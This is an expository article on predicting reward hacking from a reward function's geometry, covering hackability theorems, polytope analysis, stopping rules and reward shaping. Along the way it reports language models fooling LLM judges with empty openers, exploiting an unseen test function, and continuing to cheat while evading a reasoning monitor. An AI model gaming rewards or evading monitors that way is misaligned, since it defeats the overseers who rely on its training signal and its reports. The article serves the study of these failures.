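# Predicting reward hacking from the geometry of a reward function

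## Reward functions, reward hacking and what geometry means here

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system does something, a formula or another program called the reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking happens when the system finds ways to score well that fail to serve the purpose its designers intended, or that work against it. Researchers mostly notice it in the behaviour of a trained system, but some have asked whether they could predict it by examining the reward function beforehand. Warning signs might include a reward that jumps when its input barely changes, an isolated high score on an odd input, or erratic scores on inputs that seldom occur. These are features of the reward function's shape, or geometry, which is why researchers describe them with landscape words such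 as ridge, cliff and peak.

### How training uses a reward

Textbooks describe the situation as a Markov decision process. The system is in some state, such as a position in a game. It takes an action, the action leads to a new state (perhaps with an element of chance), and the reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to having taken action a in state s. The policy, written π, is the system under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible action in each state a probability. Its return is the total reward it expects to collect:

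J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all the ways events could unfold. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a household robot as a toy example. The robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, so a policy that cleans the attic and the kitchen has a return of 4.

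Language models fit a simplified version of the same scheme. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual treatment, in which the prompt is the only state, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode ends after it. The possible actions are therefore all the texts the model could write. A model writes its answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Nearly all possible answers are so improbable that nobody will ever see them.

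In each round of training, the policy produces some answers, the reward function scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters (the numbers inside its neural network) so that answers scoring above some baseline become more probable and the others less probable. An answer that the policy never produces doesn't affect training, however high its score would have been.

### Where the scores come from

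The oldest kind of reward is a formula written by hand, such as points in a game. In mathematics, it can be a simple check. The company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with a reward that was the sum of two equally weighted checks. One tested whether the final answer was correct and in a prescribed place, such as a box, and the other tested whether the reasoning was inside prescribed tags.

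Nobody can write such a check for a helpful or well-judged answer, so developers fit a reward model instead: a neural network that learns to score answers from preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of preferring answer a₁ to answer a₀ depends only on the difference between their true scores R*:

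P(a₁ preferred to a₀) = σ(R*(s, a₁) − R*(s, a₀)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores give a chance of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. To train the network, with its own parameters θ, developers minimise the loss

L(θ) = −E[log σ(R_θ(s, a_w) − R_θ(s, a_l))]

in which a_w is the answer the annotator chose and a_l the one they turned down. The loss falls as the network scores the chosen answers further above the others. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The pairs also come from some initial model. On texts unlike anything that model wrote, the score is an extrapolation.

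A third option is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and replies YES or NO. The policy receives a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO.

For programming tasks, the reward usually comes from a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the policy's code. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) gave 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for code that passes. They deliberately left a loophole. They told the model in the prompt that a function named run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but never showed it that function. The model could therefore write its own version, and code that passed that version also received the full 3 points.

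### Proxy and true reward

The true reward is the score that would express exactly what the designers want. They seldom have it, so they train on a proxy reward instead. A well-known example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that these points would reflect how well the policy raced. The trained policy found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the policy scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

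Language models have failed in the same way, but more plainly. In one training run, Zhao and colleagues found that a policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model that had been given the correct answer, consistently marked these openers as correct.

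Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The definition requires only that such a change exist. Whether a given training run makes it also depends on how the training goes, and two common techniques in language-model training directly affect whether it does.

### The KL penalty and group-based training

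The KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. It rests on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Training then maximises the expected proxy reward minus β·D(π‖π₀), where β sets how strong the penalty is. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain the penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training text, so a policy that stays close to the reference should produce text on which the reward model makes fewer errors.

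Reward hacking can still increase the training objective despite the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Suppose a worthless answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and the judge accepts it while rejecting everything else. Raising its probability to one half adds about 6.2 units of divergence. With β at 0.04, the penalty is about 0.25, while expected reward rises by 0.5. Some developers also leave the penalty out because, as Ackermann and colleagues note, it slows training and may bring no improvement.

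Group-based training concerns the baseline. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the policy should expect to do on a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without that network. For each prompt the policy writes several answers, 64 in DeepSeekMath's own training, and each answer's advantage, the weight with which training reinforces or suppresses it, is its reward relative to the group:

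advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training reinforces an accepted answer more strongly when the judge accepts fewer answers in its group. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, work out the case of eight answers with rewards of 0 or 1. If the judge accepts only one answer, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.35 for each accepted answer if it accepts seven. On a problem too hard for the policy, a nonsense answer that happens to get past the judge is often the only one accepted in its group, so training reinforces it about seven times as strongly as it would if the judge had accepted seven answers.

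### Four things called geometry

The most literal meaning is the reward landscape, the reward as a surface over its inputs, which may be game states, images or texts. A peak is isolated when an input scores high and its neighbours score low. A ridge is a narrow chain of high-scoring inputs with a steep fall on either side, and at a cliff a slight change of input costs most of the score. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, replaces the score of an image x with the worst score of any image x′ within a small distance ρ of it:

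r̃(x) = min r(x′) over all x′ with d(x, x′) < ρ

The old and new scores nearly agree on a broad plateau, but the new score drops sharply on an isolated peak. This comparison depends on the distance d, and there is no obvious choice of d for text, a limitation that Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge in their own argument. A distance based on spelling puts "42" close to "43" and a proof far from its paraphrase, while one based on meaning does the opposite.

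The return surface is defined over the policy's parameters rather than over texts. Each point is a policy, and its height is that policy's return. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) plots this surface for 27 standard environments. It uses "cliff" for a place where the return holds steady or rises for a short distance in some direction and then drops sharply. A peak is a small region of good policies among poor ones, and a ridge is a thin line of good parameter settings. Such features can make training unstable even when the reward is what the designers want. They can also be missing when the reward is badly flawed, because the return averages the reward over answers, weighted by their probability. A worthless answer with a reward of 1 and a probability of one in a billion adds only a billionth to the height, so the surface around a starting policy can be smooth even when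 the reward landscape over texts is full of spikes.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work in a space where the reward has no bumps at all. For every state and action they record how often, with discounting, a policy takes that action in that state. These numbers are the policy's visit frequencies, η (the technical name is occupancy measure), and the return is a weighted sum of them:

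J(π) = Σ R(s, a)·η(s, a)

The frequencies that some policy can achieve form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and the corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. In this space a reward is a direction, and a corner furthest in that direction is a best policy. An isolated peak cannot exist, because a linear function on a convex solid has no local maximum below its highest one. The nearest thing to a ridge is an edge or face at right angles to the reward's direction, where every policy does equally well. Cliffs appear only when the reward itself changes. As its direction turns gradually, the best policy stays at one corner until the angle passes a critical value, then jumps to another. In an example that Karwowski and colleagues draw, with two states and two actions, a proxy starts to do damage when its angle to the true reward passes such a threshold.

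The distribution of scores is a histogram of the scores of many answers, and it doesn't record which answers are close to each other. Its far right end, the tail, matters most here. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, that is, if e^(tx)·P(score > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. An isolated peak in the landscape appears as a lone value far to the right. A ridge would thicken the tail, but so would many scattered peaks, and you can't distinguish them from the histogram. Only a hard upper limit on the score resembles a cliff; scores from a judge that gives 0 or 1 have no tail. The histogram also depends on who writes the answers. When Kwa and colleagues ran the same reward model on two kinds of text, the scores leaned slightly to the right for random tokens and to the left for text from a chat model.

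### The question in two forms

The strictest version of the question is whether reward hacking can be predicted by reward-only analysis, which examines the proxy reward without any knowledge of the true reward, the policy or how training will run. This is difficult because correct answers and flaws can both appear as isolated peaks in the reward. When a rule checks the answer to a mathematics problem, the correct answer scores 1, and changing a digit drops the score to 0. A peak of the same shape around "Thought process:" is a flaw, but telling the two apart requires knowing what the problem asked for. Reward-only analysis could still be useful if the peaks at flaws tended to be steeper or stranger than those at legitimate successes, but that needs evidence.

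The looser form of the question also considers the starting policy. For an LLM judge, Lyu and colleagues distinguish the false-positive rate, the share of problems on which the judge accepts a given bad answer as correct, from the propensity, how often the starting policy writes that answer. They sampled 174,760 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy before training, and 19 belonged to any of 14 families of bad answers that earlier work had shown to fool judges. Inspecting the judge alone would have revealed many loopholes, but this policy rarely wrote answers that could exploit them. Knowing the starting policy as well may still not be enough to predict hacking, since Deng and colleagues found that the same policy begins hacking at very different times under different training recipes.

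Predicting reward hacking before training is useful because discovering it by training takes a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues spent about 9,000 GPU hours on 325 runs with models of at most 4 billion parameters, which are tiny by commercial standards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. If developers instead punish the reward hacking they catch during training, the model may keep cheating undetected. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers lowered a model's reward whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. The model cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

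## What can be proved from the shape of the policy space

Proof can settle part of the question without any training. It starts from the hackable pairs of Skalse and colleagues. In symbols, two rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here R₁ is the true reward, R₂ is the proxy, and the harmful change is from π′ to π. If the set contains no such policies, the pair of rewards is unhackable. This is uninteresting if one reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy in the set the same return, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order. Designers would like something in between, a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never reverses its ranking of two policies.

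Such proxies exist if the policies are simple enough. Suppose a policy is a list of rooms for the household robot to clean. The true reward is 1 for each of the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and the proxy gives the same reward for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. This pair is unhackable because the two rewards never rank two lists in opposite orders. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward.

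The attic-and-bedroom proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else has a return of 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so the proxy ranks the first policy higher even though the second has the higher true return.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

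Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they are equivalent. The proof relies on the fact that return is linear in the visit frequencies, so a step of a given length and direction changes the return by the same amount wherever it starts in the space of these frequencies.

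Consider the policies that give every action some probability in every state. For these, a policy and its visit frequencies determine each other, and a small change in one is a small change in the other. So if you draw a small enough ball around the visit frequencies of such a policy, some policy achieves every point in the ball. (The ball has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.)

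Because return is linear, the points with the same true return as f, the centre of the ball, lie on a flat sheet through f, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The points with the same proxy return as f also lie on such a sheet. If the two sheets differ, they cut the ball into four wedges. In one wedge, the proxy return is higher than at f and the true return is lower. That wedge contains a policy, so the pair is hackable.

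An unhackable pair must therefore share a single sheet. The two returns must also increase towards the same side of it, because otherwise any step off the sheet would raise one and lower the other, making the pair hackable. So the two returns rank all policies within the ball identically. This extends to policies outside the ball because returns are linear in visit frequencies. Shrinking the visit frequencies of any two policies towards f by the same factor, until both points are inside the ball, doesn't change how either return ranks them.

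The theorem still holds for two smaller sets of policies that training could plausibly produce: those whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is, and those that nearly always take the same action in each state. The proof only requires that a set contain a small ball, and both of these do.

The proof does not depend on whether the reward is smooth or jagged, so a pair of rewards can be hackable without any ridges, cliffs or isolated peaks. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward shaped like a smooth hill and a proxy shaped like a step, which looks like a harmless simplification of the hill. Suppose three neighbouring positions A, B and C have true rewards of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never ranks two positions in the wrong order. But moving from B to A or C with equal probability has an expected true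 reward of 0.55, which is better than the 0.4 for staying, and an expected proxy reward of 0.5, which is worse than the 1 for staying. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, which makes the pair hackable.

I.e. hackability in this sense is nearly universal, and so it can't separate the rewards that will cause trouble from those that won't.

### Finite sets of policies and learned world models

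The result changes if there are only finitely many policies, as when every policy must be deterministic. Skalse and colleagues proved that any true reward then has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. Their proof gradually rotates the true reward until it points the opposite way. The ranking of the policies stays the same at first, but eventually two policies that had different returns become equal, just before they would swap places. The reward at that moment ties policies that the true reward ranks differently but reverses the order of no pair, so it is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

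*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) makes a small correction to the original statement by requiring that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one line. If they do, all the differences in return vanish at the same moment, and the proxy at that moment is trivial. The simplest case is a set of two policies, which a proxy can rank correctly, rank wrongly or treat as equal. None of these options gives an interesting unhackable proxy.

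Even in its corrected form, the theorem is of limited use to a designer. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the construction starts from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have. Neural-network policies also vary continuously, so during training they don't normally form a finite set. A finite set might arise later, for instance when a developer chooses among ten finished policies.

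Bhamidipaty and colleagues mainly studied errors in world models, the learned simulators that some systems train inside. A world model predicts which state will follow each action, and it may be wrong even when the reward is exactly right. By analogy with hackability, they call two transition models (such as the real one and the learned one) exploitable if some pair of policies ranks one way under the first and the other way under the second.

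The proof with flat sheets doesn't carry over, because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead use the gradient of the return at a given policy, which is the direction of change that raises the return fastest. If the gradients under the two models point in different directions, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other, so the models are exploitable. If the gradients instead point the same way at every policy in some small region, the models must rank all policies identically. This is because return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, and for such functions this agreement extends from a small region to all policies. So over all stochastic policies, any two non-trivial world models that don't rank policies identically are exploitable. The argument uses only the returns, so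 the theorem about hackable rewards follows as a special case.

The guarantee for rewards does not extend to world models when the set of policies is finite. A counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the maximum reward at every step, one earns nothing, and the third falls in between, whatever the transition probabilities are. All world models therefore rank the three policies identically, so every unexploitable pair of world models is also equivalent. This is harmless here, since no world model could give a wrong ranking, but it rules out a general theorem guaranteeing useful simplifications.

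They do obtain a positive result by ignoring small errors. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions, that is, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event after a single step. Call the models ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies and each model puts the gap between the two at more than ε. This cannot happen as long as

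1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½·[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. If the learned model is off by at most 1 percentage point (δ = 0.01) and the designer tolerates misjudgements of up to 1 unit of return, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model ten times as accurate extends it to about 33. The formula gives a guarantee, but its main input, δ, measures the learned model's distance from the real environment, which examining the model alone won't reveal.

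### Following training through the polytope

We have to follow the route that training takes to learn more than that some harmful change exists. Karwowski and colleagues do this in the polytope of visit frequencies. With two states and two actions, there are four visit frequencies, but constraints confine them to a flat two-dimensional figure. Every policy's visit frequencies lie in this figure, so only the part of a reward's direction that lies in its plane affects how policies rank. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project the proxy and true rewards onto that plane and measure the angle between the projections. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

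If training roughly follows steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, a policy that starts inside the polytope moves straight in the proxy's direction. The true return then rises too if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees.

The policy eventually reaches a face, where at least one visit frequency is zero because the policy has stopped taking some action in some state. That frequency can't go any lower, so the policy can't continue in its original direction. Instead, it moves along the face in whichever available direction raises the proxy return fastest. The proxy return keeps rising, though more slowly. The true return may rise or fall, because the new direction may point away from the true reward even though the original direction did not.

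When the policy reaches a face of the policy space, the true return can fall only if the angle between the proxy and true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. A face that the policy meets nearly head-on is therefore the most dangerous, because even a small error in the proxy can then make the true return fall. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. The policy therefore meets later faces more nearly head-on, and the risk grows as training continues.

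An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the true reward. The polytope is two-dimensional, and the proxy points in the direction (1, 0). Training starts at (0, 1), reaches a face at (1, 1), and moves along it to a corner at (1.5, 0.134), where the proxy return is highest. The example compares two possible true rewards, both of length 1, one tilted upwards from the proxy by 50 degrees and the other by 20.

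| Position | Proxy return | True return, 50 degrees | True return, 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 1) | 0 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Reaches the face, (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| End of the slide, (1.5, 0.134) | 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.46 |

When the true reward is tilted 50 degrees upwards from the proxy, the true return rises and then falls by about a quarter. At 20 degrees it rises all the way. The slide points 60 degrees downwards from the proxy, so the true return falls along the slide when the upward tilt is more than 30 degrees, which puts the true reward more than 90 degrees from the slide. The proxy, the policy set and the path are the same in both cases, so knowing all three perfectly isn't enough to predict whether the true return will fall.

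The direction of the tilt can matter as well as its size. If the true reward is tilted 50 degrees downwards instead, it points almost along the slide, and the true return rises from −0.77 to −0.12 and then to 0.86.

### How often the true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in small artificial environments: square grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff the agent could slip over, environments with random transitions among up to 512 states, and trees. In each environment they drew two rewards at random, took one as the true reward, and blended in the other by increasing amounts to produce ten proxies. They computed the policies directly instead of training them by trial and error, and varied how strongly they optimised each policy for its proxy, from nearly random behaviour to nearly the best possible.

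The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This shows that the effect can occur without a carefully contrived proxy, but the percentage depends heavily on the setup. The rewards were random numbers rather than designed, and a fall of any size counted, so we can't conclude that about a fifth of real reward functions have this problem.

### Stopping before the fall

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Let π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on be the successive policies along the path, and write ‖MR₁‖ for the length of the projected proxy, which is now R₁ in Karwowski and colleagues' notation. Training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

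(J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ)·‖MR₁‖

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance in the next step. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy, the condition simplifies to cos φ < sin θ, or φ + θ > 90°. In that case, some reward within θ of the proxy is more than 90° from the step, so the step would lower the return under that reward. If φ + θ is at most 90°, the step cannot lower the return under any reward within θ of the proxy.

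In the two-dimensional example, the proxy gains 1 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.5 on the slide. With a bound of 50 degrees, the rule stops training at the face because 0.5 is less than the sine of the bound, 0.77. With a bound of 20 degrees, the sine is only 0.34, so training continues. Both decisions are right for the true rewards in the table. But with the 50-degree bound, the rule also stops at the face when the true reward is tilted 50 degrees downwards, which leaves the true return at −0.12 when it could have reached 0.86.

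In the experiments, this cautious rule prevented the fall in every case, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10% to 44% depending on the environment. The averages were lowest in the environments with random transitions. The median loss there was only about 0.1%, so a minority of large losses accounts for most of the 10%. In the cliff environments, the median loss was above 40%. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for when avoiding a fall is essential.

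The rule also needs the angle θ, which cannot be calculated from the proxy alone. One suggestion is to estimate θ from how a reward model learned and how much data it had, or by asking experts to evaluate some behaviour directly. If the true angle is larger than the estimate, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without the rule. Estimating θ from a reward model's accuracy is risky because accuracy on test data may not last once the policy changes. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a sufficiently low test error limits the damage, but also that a reward model with a low error on its data can still produce a policy far worse than the best one.

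A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a post in which Karwowski and colleagues presented the work, argued that it makes little sense to assume any bound on how far the proxy is from the true goal, because in the serious failures the proxy stops approximating that goal at all in some regime. The framework can represent such a breakdown, but the angle may stay small. For example, a single prompt might have a huge number of possible answers, 99 of them correct, and a judge might accept those 99 and one piece of nonsense. The angle between this proxy and the true reward is only about 6 degrees, yet a policy that writes only the nonsense has the highest possible proxy return and a true return of zero. The objection seems right that a small angle doesn't rule out a serious failure, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which holds whenever the bound does.

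The rule is also hard to apply in practice. It needs the policy's visit frequencies, and estimating these in a large environment takes a lot of resources and gives noisy results. Computing the steepest path exactly is infeasible because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so Karwowski and colleagues had to approximate the path in their experiments.

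### Whether training finds the harmful change

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a pair counts as hackable even if the only misranked policies are ones that training would never produce. A robot learning to wash dishes won't discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. They suggest that a better measure would weight each misranked pair of policies by the chance of encountering it during training, but this requires assumptions about training that their theorem doesn't need.

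Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the original definition too restrictive and replace it with one relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a lower true return than the base policy achieves. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, average speed is the proxy and total commuting time measures the true goal. Higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, but this correlation breaks down when a policy optimises for speed.

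The same run can count as reward hacking under one definition but not the other. In the two-dimensional example with the true reward at 50 degrees, the true return rises from 0.77 to 1.41, then falls to 1.07. Because it ends above its starting value, Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't call this reward hacking if the start is the base policy. With the true reward at 80 degrees, the true return would rise from 0.98 to 1.16, then fall to 0.39, which is below its starting value.

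Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a suitable penalty for moving visit frequencies away from those of the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true return. The penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), optimises for the worst case among sufficiently correlated rewards. Both approaches require information about the correlation, just as the stopping rule requires θ.

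Another gap between the theorems and practice is that the theorems assume steepest ascent. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar, 2024) analyses a training method that takes a different route. Its visit frequencies move through the inside of the polytope, using a measure of distance that depends on the current frequencies, and still converge on the best proxy return. Two methods can therefore reach the same corner through different policies, and the true return may peak at different times or, for one of them, not peak at all.

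The true reward can also rise and fall in a different pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies families of policies controlled by a single setting, such as how strongly a system selects for high proxy scores. Under fairly general conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as the setting increases or reverses exactly once, so there is at most one best setting. This need not hold for a path along the faces of a polytope, which changes direction at every new face. In three or more dimensions, the true return can fall along one face and rise along the next.

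How far training goes matters at least as much as the route it takes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its formal setting, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy was specified with an astronomical amount of information. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxies still lead to better outcomes than the present.

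Ordinary training may stall long before it reaches the proxy's best policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient, the usual family of training methods for language models, in a simplified case with one prompt and exact gradients. They prove that training can stall near a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if the starting policy produces that answer more often than the best one. The same would apply to a loophole that has the highest score but that the policy rarely produces, so training may settle on another answer first.

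They also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect training for a limited time. Let Z be the set of answers that the proxy scores wrongly, and π₀(Z) the probability that the starting policy writes any of them. Training on the proxy and training on the true reward produce policies within a total variation distance ε of each other up to time T, provided that

π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ·exp(10B²T))

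Here Δ is the largest error in the scores, and B is the length of the longest feature vector, the list of numbers that represents an answer in this simplified policy. An answer's influence on each update is proportional to its current probability, so a rare answer has little effect on its own probability. The steepest ascent that Karwowski and colleagues analyse works directly on the visit frequencies, so it does not have this limit.

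The condition tightens quickly as training lengthens. With Δ and B both equal to 1 and a permitted difference of 0.01, the total starting probability of the wrongly scored answers can be at most about one in a million if T is 1, and about four in 100 billion if T is 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so exceeding these limits doesn't mean hacking will follow.

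## Equivalent rewards with different shapes, and distances between rewards

Two rewards can have very different shapes and still rank every policy in the same order. One may be full of ridges and cliffs while the other is flat almost everywhere. This makes it harder to predict reward hacking from shape, because you first have to know whether a feature such as a ridge affects which policies score well.

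### A ridge that no policy can exploit

Developers often add bonuses to a reward to guide a policy towards a distant goal. A safe way of doing this is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The developer chooses a number Φ(s), the potential, for every state s, and adds a bonus to each move from a state s to a state s′:

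F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any route, the potential of each state after the first is added to the discounted total on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the two terms cancel. In an endless episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

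Suppose a robot starts at the left end of a corridor of five cells and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right end, with γ = 0.9. The developer sets Φ to 100 in the middle cell and to 0 everywhere else. Entering the middle cell now adds 0.9 × 100 = 90 to the reward, leaving it subtracts 100, and each step of waiting there subtracts 10. On a plot, this is a ridge 90 times as high as the reward for reaching the goal. But if the robot walks straight through, it loses the 100 one step after it gains the 90, so discounting reduces the loss to 90 and the two cancel. If the robot waits in the cell forever instead, the discounted penalties for waiting also add up to 90. The straight walk has a return of 0.729 with or without the ridge.

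Whether the bonuses cancel, and so whether this ridge is harmless, depends on the discount factor and on where the episode ends, which a plot of the reward doesn't show. If training used a discount factor of 0.8 with the same bonuses, a robot that entered the middle cell and stayed there would collect 90 and lose only 40, so it would never go on to the goal. The robot would also keep the 90 if the episode ended in the middle cell, which is why shaping in finite episodes requires a potential of zero in every final state.

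Shaping can also change how easily a policy learns, although it doesn't change the ranking. Müller and Kudenko (2025) report in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that how much shaping helps depends on the learner's initial estimates of each action's value and on the size of the other rewards.

### Smooth rewards that are wrong

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any change to a reward that isn't potential-based, other than rescaling by a positive number, can make a worse policy score best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.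 The mistake was leaving out that penalty, which a potential-based bonus would have included automatically, though a steady bonus for progress looks harmless on a plot.

Multiplying any reward by −1 leaves its steepness unchanged at every point but reverses its ranking of policies. In the corridor, a reward that falls by 0.1 per cell from left to right is as smooth as one that rises by 0.1, but it sends the robot to the wrong end. A measure that uses only the size of the changes gives both rewards the same score.

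### What is left for language models

A language model's episode ends after one answer, so only the prompt can have a non-zero potential. The shaping bonus is therefore −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer to that prompt. The only other harmless change is to multiply all scores by the same positive number.

This makes language-model rewards easier to interpret than the corridor's. If one answer scores far above all the others to the same prompt, shaping can't be the explanation, and a policy gains by writing that answer, which may of course be the correct one. A cliff between two prompts can still leave the best answers unchanged, for example if adding a comma to a prompt raises the scores of all its answers by 5. Shaping also becomes a possible explanation again if the developer rewards each step of a model's reasoning, because each partial answer is then a state.

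Rescaling a reward changes any raw measurement of its sharpness, but not how it ranks policies. If a small edit to an answer changes a reward model's score by at most 2, multiplying all the scores by 50 raises that limit to 100. The rescaling may not affect training either, since group-based training divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which cancels the factor of 50. In training that adds a KL penalty to the raw reward, the rescaling is equivalent to dividing the penalty's coefficient β by 50. A sharpness indicator therefore needs to be relative to something, such as the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt.

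### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) searches among a reward's many equivalent forms for the simplest one and plots that. A neural network represents the potential Φ, and gradient descent adjusts it to minimise a loss. One loss is the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are zero nearly everywhere. In the corridor, it would favour removing the 90 and the −100, leaving only the 1 at the goal. Another loss is the average difference between the rewards of successive moves, which favours smooth rewards. The method only needs to query the original reward, so it works on any kind of reward model.

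The method worked well when the original reward was simple. In a 10 by 10 grid, Jenner and Gleave added three kinds of shaping, one of them random, to two rewards and recovered something close to the originals. In mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, they recovered the original exactly, up to a constant, from two of three shaped versions.

Learned rewards were harder to simplify. In the grid, rewards trained on preference comparisons still looked very noisy after preprocessing, although the goal stood out somewhat more. Rewards inferred from demonstrations differed even further from the true reward. In mountain car, the learned rewards became clearly simpler but kept some noise. Jenner and Gleave think this noise is probably real error, because preprocessing had produced clean curves from shaped versions of the true reward.

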